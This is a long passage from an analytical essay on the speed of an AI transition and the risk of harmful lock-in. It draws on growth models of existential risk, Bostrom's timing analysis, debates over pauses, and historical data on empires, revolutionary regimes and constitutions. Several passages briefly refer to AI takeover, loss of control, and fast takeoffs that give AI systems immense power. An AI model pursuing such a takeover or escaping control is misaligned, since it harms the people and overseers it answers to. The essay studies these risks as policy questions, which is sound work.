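| South Africa's interim constitution, 1994 | A referendum, then new elections | Replaced in 1997 |

The interim arrangements that lasted varied in quality. Germany's Basic Law has protected civil rights for more than seventy years. Taiwan's Temporary Provisions gave the president emergency powers and, from 1960, allowed Chiang Kai-shek to stay in office beyond the constitution's two-term limit.

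Five cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that much depends on what happens if negotiators fail. If the old terms continue, anyone who benefits from them has a reason to delay. South Africa's negotiators had two years to adopt a permanent constitution and finished on time. If they had missed the deadline and then lost a referendum, they would have had to stand for election again.

A fixed date for renegotiation may come too late for an AGI project. If effective compute doubled every month, a five-year term would allow for 60 doublings. Davidson and his colleagues think better software could provide at most about 40, so the project would use up those gains with more than a year and a half of its term left. Its founders could instead require new negotiations before it trained any system above a stated level of ability, while the other members still had bargaining power.

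Letting the whole arrangement expire would also be risky, because somebody has to guard the systems the project has already built. A more careful design would end the project's authority to build stronger AI if the talks failed, but keep the guards and inspectors in place.

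## The case that speed shortens the period of danger

Delay gives people time to learn, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to dangers that already exist. If the years between today's AI and a safer world are dangerous in themselves, it may be safer to get through them quickly. Economists have worked out this argument in detail for the risk of human extinction. It might also apply to harmful lock-in, since a long transition gives would-be dictators more years to succeed.

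### Risks of waiting and risks of the step

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes *state risks*, which build up for as long as people remain in some situation, from *step risks*, which come from moving to a new one. Asteroids are a state risk because a strike is more likely over twenty years than over ten. Switching on the first superintelligence would be a step risk if the danger depended on how well its makers had prepared rather than on how many years had passed.

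In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with heart disease. Each day without treatment carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but removes most of the daily risk if it succeeds. Operating sooner reduces the danger from the disease but doesn't make the surgery safer. Waiting might make it safer if a better surgeon is about to arrive.

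In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the reading-group series, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The case for speed depends on the state risks being larger than he judged, or on faster development adding little to the step risk.

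### A model of growth and extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*. The total danger is

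*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−*X*). Each level of technology adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there. Suppose a stretch of technology carries a risk of 0.2% a year and takes 100 years to cross. It adds 0.2 to *X*, which leaves an 82% chance of getting through. At double the speed it adds 0.1, and the chance is 90%.

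Faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous, because risky technologies arrive sooner, but it lowers the cumulative hazard, *X*, because people also leave those technologies behind sooner. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. Stopping progress forever would also make a catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate would stay above zero.

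The simplest model gives no reason to expect the danger to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second part, in which people can buy safety. Let *x* be the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety measures and giving up dangerous products. The hazard rate is then

*δ* = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Better technology raises the hazard, and a smaller *x* lowers it. Poor societies want extra consumption more than a slight reduction in risk, so they adopt each new technology and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

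In this model, humanity can survive in the very long run only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure this decline with *γ*, which has to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates. They also assume that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about 65%, and a sudden jump of ten years along the technological path raises it by only 0.7 percentage points.

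In Aschenbrenner's first version of the paper, from 2020, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth in this model brings larger yearly risks but fewer years of risk. The 2020 version was less reassuring in one respect, because Aschenbrenner found that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

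### Danger that comes from speed itself

So far the hazard depends on which technologies exist. It might also depend on how fast people introduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by letting the hazard rise with speed to the power *ζ*. The total danger from a given stretch of technology is then proportional to

speed^(*ζ* − 1)

Going faster lowers the total if *ζ* is less than 1, makes no difference if *ζ* is 1, and raises the total if *ζ* is more than 1. The economist Charles Jones has modelled risky inventions as Russian roulette, which corresponds to a *ζ* of 1 because pulling the trigger six times in an hour is as dangerous as pulling it six times in a year. If *ζ* is above 1, running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because regulators can watch only one at a time.

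Good policy can make speed safer. If faster progress raises the danger, people have a reason to spend more on safety, and in the model this response raises the break-even value of *ζ* from 1 to

1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1)

With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that is 5. But the higher threshold applies only once people are already making sacrifices for safety, and in the simulation they don't start for another 25 years. It also depends on a single safety measure covering many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new viruses does this, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

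In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation, accelerating beyond a certain speed can make humanity less safe.

### Why a takeoff may not fit the model

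The argument for acceleration requires every technology that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as (1 + *t*)^(−2), however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazard added up over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

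An AI takeoff could resemble that example. AI would accelerate software, weapons design and surveillance, while elections and trust-building would still happen at human speed. *AI acceleration* cites the growth paper to support speeding up AI in particular, but the growth paper's main result covers only balanced acceleration. That result might apply to AI if AI sped up defences and good government as much as it sped up new dangers.

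The second part of the model also assumes that somebody sets safety spending at the best level. One objection, raised in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, is that fear of conquest can lead countries to pay for dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world that does nothing to reduce AI risk, where the chance of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth raises the hazard. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer (*γ* well above 1), a planner would essentially never choose to build transformative AI. The planner faces a real trade-off only when *γ* is around 1 or lower.

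The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will ever pass, and objects that people who say it will have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. The Kuznets curve answers his objection by giving a reason for the danger to fall. But the curve describes what a well-governed civilisation would do, and arms races are one sign that ours may not be well governed.

### The window for harmful lock-in

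Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote about catastrophes that destroy nearly all human welfare, so applying their growth model to lock-in extends it. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as such a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists authoritarian lock-in among the main risks of AI, alongside loss of control and war. But most lasting bad orders would be much less terrible than extinction, and the Kuznets curve argument is much weaker for them. A rich society spends heavily to avoid extinction because almost everyone would lose by it, whereas a ruler benefits from locking in power and growth gives that ruler more money for guards and surveillance.

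A long transition could also give rulers more time to entrench themselves with AI. Some writers on AI risk point out that a stable dictatorship would need less capable AI than an AI takeover would. A system can read everyone's messages, fly police drones or pick out disloyal officials without matching humans at most work. There may be a period in which AI is good enough to keep a ruler in power but cannot yet transform the world in ways that might remove the danger. If that period lasted a year, a ruler would have little time to replace soldiers and silence opponents, whereas thirty years would give many rulers in many countries the chance to try.

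An agreement that stopped AI just short of superintelligence, as Plan A would in the mid-2030s, would prolong this window. The pause might greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI while giving governments several more years with excellent tools of repression.

A long transition could also do harm that no ruler intends. In *gradual disempowerment*, AI spreads through the economy and government without a sudden jump in ability, and people slowly lose their influence over both. A state that taxes automated companies and employs automated police needs its citizens less as taxpayers and recruits, so it has less reason to do what they want. Each step may look sensible, but together the steps could leave people unable to take control back. This undermines the assumption that a slow transition is safe, but it is a weaker argument for a fast one, because the loss depends on how much control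 people hand over, and they could hand over just as much in a fast transition.

### An illustrative model of the window

Suppose that at today's pace the period of danger lasts ten years, with a 2% chance of harmful lock-in each year. The chance of lock-in before the period ends is then 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or about 18%. Doubling the speed of AI development shortens the period to five years. How this changes the total risk depends on how the faster pace changes the yearly risk.

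| Speed of AI development | Length of window | Hazard unaffected by speed | Hazard proportional to speed | Hazard proportional to speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 years | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| Today's | 10 years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Double | 5 years | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Ten times | 1 year | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Doubling the speed cuts the total risk to 10% if the yearly hazard stays at 2%, but raises it to 33% if the hazard quadruples to 8%. As in the growth model, going faster lowers the total risk only if the yearly hazard rises by a smaller factor than the speed. Likewise, halving the speed lowers the total risk if it makes each year less than half as dangerous.

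Nobody has measured how the hazard of lock-in changes with speed, but some of its causes take time to develop however fast AI advances. A new ruler may have to wait for elections, and needs months or years to remove rivals, win over the generals and learn whom to trust. A shorter period of danger reduces these risks. Other causes, such as the leading project's advantage over its rivals, get worse with speed. If each new system also arrives before anyone has written rules for the last one, the failures may compound, and the hazard could more than double if speed doubled.

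The real hazard may include both kinds. Suppose that 1.6 percentage points of the 2% do not depend on speed and the other 0.4 grows with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then lowers the total from 18% to 15%, but the total is 18% again at four times today's speed and 34% at ten times. Halving the speed raises it to 29%, because most of the danger builds up over time regardless of speed. With these numbers, a moderate acceleration helps and an extreme one is worse than no change. Different numbers would favour a slowdown, so this example is not evidence about which speed is best.

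### Does the window close?

The model assumes that lock-in becomes unlikely once the window ends, but something would have to cause this. Superintelligent advisers might help citizens detect a planned coup, or AI systems throughout the army might refuse illegal orders. However, the same progress would also improve the tools of repression, and a ruler could forbid the helpful systems. If the hazard stays at 2% a year indefinitely, lock-in is eventually certain, however fast AI develops.

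In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects that safe superintelligence could eventually reduce many of civilisation's risks. But he would not be surprised if the first years after its creation were still dangerous. If the danger lasts for five years after superintelligence arrives, however quickly it arrives, faster development shortens only the dangerous period before its arrival.

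A more serious difficulty is that the period of danger may end because somebody has already locked in an order. If one government gains overwhelming power, or sets up AI-enforced rule that would protect it from every rival, nobody else can lock in a different order. Ending the period sooner this way is no benefit unless that government's order is a good one.

We can add this possibility to the model as a step risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the arrival of superintelligence itself produces a harmful lock-in. The total risk from the window and the step is then 43% at today's speed and 37% at double the speed, with the yearly hazard unchanged. But if the faster pace raises the step risk from 30% to 40%, the total is 46%, which is worse than at today's speed. The break-even point is a step risk of about 37%, so a fairly small loss of preparation could cancel the benefit of a shorter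 window.

The window argument may also overstate what a ruler can achieve with modest AI. Someone who seizes power early still has to keep it while AI improves, and a foreign country with better systems could overthrow a regime that relied on older ones. Such a ruler has locked in very little unless the regime lasts until permanent control becomes possible. A long window lets more dictators gain power, but it also leaves more time for them to lose it before that point.

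### Slowdowns that concentrate power

Some ways of slowing AI down make harmful lock-in more likely each year. Carlsmith sees little danger of this when a company drops out of the race. The danger is also somewhat smaller when a company uses up its own lead on safety work without imposing restraint on others, although racing to gain that lead can concentrate power. He is fairly comfortable with ordinary national regulation, because an agency can approve AI systems without owning them, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any.

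International restraint is harder to separate from control of the technology. To judge whether an American system is safe, inspectors would have to study its design. If some of them worked for China, American officials would expect the secrets to leak, perhaps into a hidden Chinese project. Carlsmith sees no obvious neutral party that could do the inspections. Countries might therefore pool everything in a single project, or a dominant power might force restraint on everyone else, and either would put a great deal of power in few hands.

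Broader controls are more tempting to misuse. Governments can regulate uranium strictly without watching the people who use the electricity it produces. But AI chips themselves have many legitimate uses, so strictly controlling who may use them and for what would reach into ordinary business and private life. Whoever ran the system would have great power over the economy, and an elected government that was turning authoritarian could use that power to stay in office.

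Controlling chips alone would also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Research might slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times. To stop such projects, inspectors would have to look for people working on algorithms as well as for large data centres, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance required much more frightening than controls on chips. He thinks a large coalition could hold a pause based on computing power for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

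We can add the risk from enforcement to the model. Suppose that halving the speed cuts the yearly hazard from 2% to 0.5%, so that the total risk is 10% over twenty years instead of 18% over ten. If there is also a 0.5% risk each year that someone takes over the system that enforces the slowdown, the total returns to 18%. A fairly small yearly risk of takeover can therefore cancel the benefit of an otherwise effective slowdown.

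Restraint also carries a risk for democracies: if they are ahead and regulate themselves while authoritarian rivals do not, they may lose their lead, and an authoritarian government might become permanently dominant. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. But he points out that unrestrained development concentrates power, in companies as well as governments, and that a slower pace leaves time to build checks and balances. Controls on development could have expiry dates and several independent overseers. He still favours serious work on restraint, and wants governments at least to have the option of slowing down if they find strong evidence of danger.

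A fast transition might not avoid heavy controls either. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states are much more powerful than they were when the printing press spread, and that they reliably give up their commitment to liberty once a danger becomes visible enough. If so, a rapid advance that frightened governments could lead to the same controls as a planned slowdown, with less time to write in safeguards.

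### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines how long superintelligence could be delayed before the delay did people alive now more harm than good. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only options were to build it now or never, building it would raise people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

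Waiting is better if safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if people launched today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate of 2.5% and *m*₁ the later rate of about 0.07%. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If *p* is 50%, the formula gives the following results.

| Yearly fall in the risk of disaster | Best wait | Risk at launch |
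|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense only when research progresses at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the real system. In many cases the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

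Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI research into places with less public oversight and make a coup easier. They might build a strong control apparatus that pushes society toward totalitarianism. Or research on chips and algorithms might continue during the pause and cause explosive progress when it ended. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* similarly argues that a pause raises the chance of a fast takeoff that gives one or a few AI systems immense power. Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban could prevent secret military projects, but it might become permanent.

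In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's calculation as a whole. He argues that it leaves out future generations, whose existence is at stake, and mostly ignores what living people want apart from long and pleasant lives. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of universal death in return for living to 1,000. He says that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom does state that he considers only existing people and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström replies that a researcher is still responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first.

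Counting future generations greatly changes the answer. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, and the average person's annual risk of death at 0.75%. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He expects this standard to justify a few years of well-run delay and possibly many more.

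Neither calculation accounts for who would rule afterwards, and this matters most for the late pause that Bostrom recommends. A company that held back its AGI for a year of tests would have a system that nobody else had. Its leaders, or a government that took over the company, could secretly use copies while the public waited. Researchers would learn less about the final system from an earlier pause, but nobody would be in that position. If the pause has to come late, outsiders would need to be able to see what every copy was doing.

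## How long empires, regimes and constitutions have lasted

Most Chinese emperors had short reigns, but the office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that half of all reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended within ten years. The risk of a reign ending was about 7% a year, however long the emperor had ruled. Researchers have made similar estimates for empires, regimes and constitutions. Few of them recorded how quickly the founders worked, so most of the evidence about speed is indirect.

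### A constant risk for empires

In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the mean was about 220 years, and the lifetimes were distributed as if every empire faced the same constant risk of collapse, about 0.45% a year. An empire that had lasted three centuries was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had lasted ten years.

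A constant hazard rate closely fits the lifespans of the empires in Arbesman's list. It predicts that 15 would last less than a century, and 14 did. It also predicts that 10 or 11 would last more than 300 years, and nine did.

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires, which lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. He found no statistically significant departure from a constant hazard rate, but this does not prove that the rate was constant. He also estimated the mean from the same data he was testing, which makes a good fit more likely.

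He also estimated each empire's size over time by counting how many modern countries it covered. Only empires that lasted three centuries or more shrank noticeably before they fell. Shorter-lived ones typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until the end, so an order's reach is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

Arbesman's data came from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires on historical maps. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that the lists rest on research from the 1970s and earlier. Later researchers added several large states he had missed, such as Axum in East Africa.

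A bigger problem for the question of speed is that about half the data exclude an empire's rise. These data come from *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera 1978), which measures duration from when an empire reached 80% of its stable maximum size until it fell to 50%. Rome, for example, enters Arbesman's list around the time of Augustus, after most of its conquests. The constant hazard rate therefore describes established empires and may not apply to the first years of a new order.

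### Whether states become more fragile with age

A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), found instead that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age. The pattern appeared both in 324 premodern states from the MOROS (Mortality of States) database and in 291 political units from Seshat, a database of historical societies.

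The risk that a state will end rises at first and then levels off, so a few states can last for millennia. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) lists possible reasons for the early rise in the risk to states, including growing inequality, conflict within the elite and damage to the environment. Scheffer and his colleagues have not yet tested which of these matter.

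The two patterns have different implications for a new order. One column of the table below uses Arbesman's constant rate. In the other, the yearly risk starts at 0.1%, climbs steadily to 0.7% at age 200 and stays there. The numbers in this second column are illustrative, chosen so that the average lifetime is about the same in both cases.

| Chance that a state survives | Constant risk | Risk that rises, then levels off |
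|---|---|---|
| Its first 50 years | 80% | 92% |
| Its first 100 years | 63% | 78% |
| Its first 200 years | 40% | 45% |
| Another 100 years after reaching 200 | 63% | 50% |

If the risk of collapse is constant, surviving a difficult founding does not make an order any safer afterwards. If the risk rises with age, an order is safest when it is new, so its success in the first fifty years is weak evidence about the next two hundred. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires the risk to keep falling, which happens in neither case. A government that used AI to make each century safer than the last would differ from premodern states, which on average did not become safer over time.

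The studies may differ partly because Arbesman's sample was too small to reveal ageing. In the table, the two patterns predict that 40% and 45% of empires survive to age 200, a difference of only two empires in a sample of 41. Counting from maturity may also have hidden some of the early rise in risk, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Ciliberti counted from each empire's founding and still found no ageing.

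The choice of states also affects the results. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out 30 political units because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. One of them is Elam, in what is now Iran, which is the longest-lived empire in Arbesman's list, at 1,000 years, and one of the two longest-lived in Ciliberti's, at about 2,000. Leaving out such long-lived cases makes the risk of a state ending look higher at old ages.

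Kemp also required a state to have institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that broke up as soon as he died might not qualify, so MOROS may leave out some of the weakest and most quickly founded states. That would make young states look safer than they were.

The databases also combine very different endings. Kemp's dates mark what historians conventionally treat as the end of a state, from total collapse to a change of dynasty. Rome's transition from republic to empire counts as an ending, although the city, the army and much of the law continued. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

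Even a constant rate of collapse across a group of states does not show that each state's risk is constant. The economics blog Noahpinion (2014) compares states to walls under cannon fire. A wall that has withstood 200 cannonballs is probably sturdier than one that has withstood two, because weak walls tend to fall sooner. If half of all states have a 2% yearly risk of collapse and the other half 0.2%, the average risk among surviving states starts at 1.1% and falls below 0.5% after a century, although no state has become stronger. If the average stays level, individual states may be growing more fragile while the weakest drop out.

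Resilience notes that many premodern states were predatory, and that some collapses left most people better off. By one estimate, inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of its theoretical maximum.

### Empires that rose slowly

Taagepera is unusual in having measured the speed of founding. He took up Olson's idea that rapid growth is destabilising and asked whether it also applied to territory. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, defined an empire's rise time *R* as the years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its stable maximum size. Its duration *D* was the time it spent above half that size. The median duration of 78 large states was 130 years, and it had not changed in five millennia. Slow risers tended to last longer, with an average trend of

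*D* = 25 × √*R*

On this trend, an empire that took four times as long to rise would last twice as long. One that rose in 25 years would last 125 years, and one that took 100 years would last 250. The correlation is weak, and about half of the empires lasted longer than the formula predicts. Taagepera returned to the question in a 2024 book, *More People, Fewer States*, whose chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* again associates slow growth with durability. The median empire lasted 2.5 times as long as it took to rise, but the ratio varied enormously.

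Part of the association between rise time and duration follows from their definitions. The years in which an empire grows from 50% to 80% of its maximum size count toward both. If growth is symmetrical, this overlap is about half the rise time. It accounts for about 70 of the 296 years that the formula predicts for an empire that rose in 140 years, and 10 of the 112 years for one that rose in 20. Without the overlap, the slow riser still lasts more than twice as long, 226 years against 102. But this comparison still favours slow risers, because an empire can only have a rise time of 140 years if it survives that long.

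The evidence is weakest for the fastest foundings. Taagepera warns that most rise times of 20 years or less are doubtful. Some are probably too short, and in other cases a new ruler took over an existing empire instead of building one. The formula gives a duration of 25 years for a rise of one year, but the data cannot support that prediction.

Territory can also stay together for much longer than a state's rulers, laws and property systems last. Taagepera treats Russia as one continuous state from medieval Muscovy through the tsars and the Soviet Union to the present federation, and China as one state from the Manchu conquest to the People's Republic. Both rose slowly and kept most of their land for centuries.

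### Regimes born of revolution

Some regimes that began in rapid change have lasted a long time. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. They averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for other autocracies, according to Inkstick's *revolutions and lasting change part ii*.

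Two members of the team, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, develop the argument in their book *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), whose opening chapter is *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*. They define a social revolution as one in which a mass movement violently overthrows a regime, the old state collapses, and the new rulers rapidly transform society. This excludes military coups and the peaceful uprisings of 1989. Only 20 regimes since 1900 qualify. Eighteen are on a list of 355 autocracies, and the other two, in Finland and Hungary, fell within months.

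In Levitsky and Way's analysis, 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. Revolutionary regimes were about a fifth as likely as other autocracies to break down in any given year. The difference remained after Levitsky and Way allowed for income, economic growth, oil wealth and type of regime. Revolutionary regimes were still less than half as likely to fall each year when compared only with other regimes run by a ruling party.

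The explanation starts with a regime that is weak. Revolutionaries usually take over a shattered state with few reliable soldiers and often no effective party. Most new governments in that position would look for allies. Revolutionary ones instead seize property, attack religious institutions or try to export their revolution, which provokes armed resistance at home and abroad. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to civil or foreign war. If the regime survives, Levitsky and Way argue, the fighting strengthens it in three ways:

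- The ruling elite becomes cohesive, because its members expect to lose everything if the regime falls. Vietnam's Communist leadership had no defections during the whole war against the United States.
- The army becomes loyal, because the revolutionaries built it themselves and their own comrades command it. In Cuba the civilian and military leaders were largely the same people.
- Rival centres of power disappear, because the government uses the war to destroy opposing parties, armies and other independent organisations. Later protesters then have no strong organisation to join.

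Each of these protects against a common cause of collapse: splits among leaders, coups and mass protest. Levitsky and Way think the process also explains why these regimes have strong ruling parties. Fidel Castro governed Cuba for six years before founding its Communist Party, so the party cannot explain how the regime survived those first six years.

The evidence for elite cohesion is hard to assess. Levitsky and Way count an elite as cohesive if senior figures rarely defect, even in a crisis. They treat the purges under Stalin and Mao as signs of cohesion because the victims' colleagues did not break away. But officials may also stay silent because they are terrified, and a regime held together by fear could behave differently once the fear eased.

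Six of the 20 revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way identify ended within 12 years: those in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia, Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Bolivia. In Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan, the regime's radicalism provoked a foreign military response that destroyed it. The 71% figure appears to leave out Finland and Hungary, because the list of 355 regimes covers only those that lasted to the end of their first calendar year. Including them lowers the figure to about 64%. The same rule excludes other short-lived autocracies, so the comparison between the two groups is probably still fair.

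The dates of the 20 regimes make it possible to estimate the hazard rate at different ages, counting up to 2022.

| Age of revolutionary regime | Regimes that ended | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 years | 6 | 3% |
| 13th to 44th year | 1 | 0.25% |
| After that | 4 | 2.4% |

The risk fell to about a twelfth of its early level, the kind of fall a lasting order needs, but later rose again. Three of the four late endings came in 1990 and 1991, when communist rule collapsed in Yugoslavia, Albania and the Soviet Union. These rates are rough because they are based on only 11 endings, but they suggest that a regime can be very secure for a generation and still be vulnerable to a shock its founders never faced.

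Levitsky and Way do not measure how quickly regimes were founded, although rapid social transformation is part of their definition. Russia's Bolsheviks took the capital within days and fought their civil war afterwards, whereas China's Communists fought for two decades before they governed the country. The two regimes were similarly durable, which suggests that their durability came from the struggle rather than the speed of the takeover. Huntington had similarly argued that ruling parties that won power easily tended to weaken.

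Revolutionaries who retreated from radical change often faced less violent resistance, but their regimes were less stable afterwards. Levitsky and Way put Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau and Algeria in this group. Algeria's regime has lasted since 1962, so moderation does not always make a regime short-lived.

If this explanation is right, a quick and bloodless AI takeover would lack the long struggle that made revolutionary elites cohesive. Obedient AI forces could replace the loyal army and might destroy every rival organisation. But the people giving the orders might have little to hold them together and could still fight over who controlled those forces.

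The study compares autocracies only with one another, so it cannot show whether revolution generally produces a more durable order than negotiation. Its sample excludes negotiated transitions to democracy, such as South Africa's in 1994. Inkstick reports that democracies founded through revolution tend to be fragile, so the durability advantage may be limited to dictatorships.

The strengths that Levitsky and Way describe protected some of the deadliest regimes in history from the consequences of their own policies. Stalin's government survived the famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine, and Mao's survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. A more fragile regime might have fallen, and its people might have been better off.

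### The short lives of constitutions

Constitutions usually don't last as long as empires. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied written national constitutions since 1789. They counted a constitution as ended when a country replaced or suspended it, but not when the country amended it. The median lifespan was about 19 years. If the chance of ending were the same every year, it would be about 3.6% a year, eight times Arbesman's figure for empires.

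Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton treat a constitution as a bargain that powerful groups can reopen. Each group keeps to it as long as it expects to do worse by starting again. Wars, coups and economic crises can change that calculation, and so can a gradual shift in power, much as in Powell's model of agreements between rivals. Three features of a constitution make it more likely to survive:

- *Inclusion* means that many groups take part in writing and approving it. They then have a stake in defending it, and they know its terms well enough to notice violations and resist together.
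- *Flexibility* means that people can amend it without great difficulty, so a group that gains power can win changes without overthrowing the whole document.
- *Detail* means that it settles many questions explicitly. This leaves less to quarrel about later, and groups that have spent a long time bargaining over the details have more to lose if they abandon them.

India's constitution, in force since 1950, is extremely long and has had more than a hundred amendments. The United States Constitution is short and very hard to amend, and its authors excluded most of the population. It has survived partly because judges have reinterpreted it, which gives it some of the flexibility the text lacks.

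These are associations, and some may reflect the kind of country that writes an inclusive constitution. A society whose main groups already trust one another can more easily include them all in the drafting, and its constitution might have lasted even without an inclusive process.

Constitutions and the regimes that write them also last for different lengths of time. The Chinese Communist Party has governed under four constitutions since 1954. Mexico's constitution of 1917 is still in force, although the party that ruled under it for most of the twentieth century lost power in 2000. A dictator can also leave a constitution in place for decades and ignore it, so the long life of a constitution is weak evidence that anyone was governed by its rules.

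*The Endurance of National Constitutions* explains how long constitutions last mainly by their design and the crises they face, not by how long they took to draft. But two of the three design features take time to achieve, because they require consulting many groups and bargaining over detailed terms. A constitution written during a takeoff of a few months would probably be weak on both, unless people had done much of the work in advance.

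An easy amendment procedure, by contrast, takes only a few sentences to write. Hurried founders could include one and leave the details until more people could take part. Their constitution might then last longer, though perhaps with few of its original rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on who controls the amendments. A broad majority could use them to correct the founders' mistakes, but a ruling party with enough votes could use them to legally abolish limits on its power.

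## Rapid foundings in history and what survived them

Databases of empires and regimes record when an order began and ended, but seldom which parts of it outlasted the rest. Individual cases can show this. Useful questions about each rapid founding are how fast the change was, what the founders inherited, what soon ended and what lasted. English parliamentary government, which took nearly six centuries to develop, is a slow case for comparison.

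### Qin and Alexander

The king of Qin, a state in western China, conquered his six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC and took the title of First Emperor. He announced that his descendants would rule for ten thousand generations. He died in 210 BC, revolts began the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

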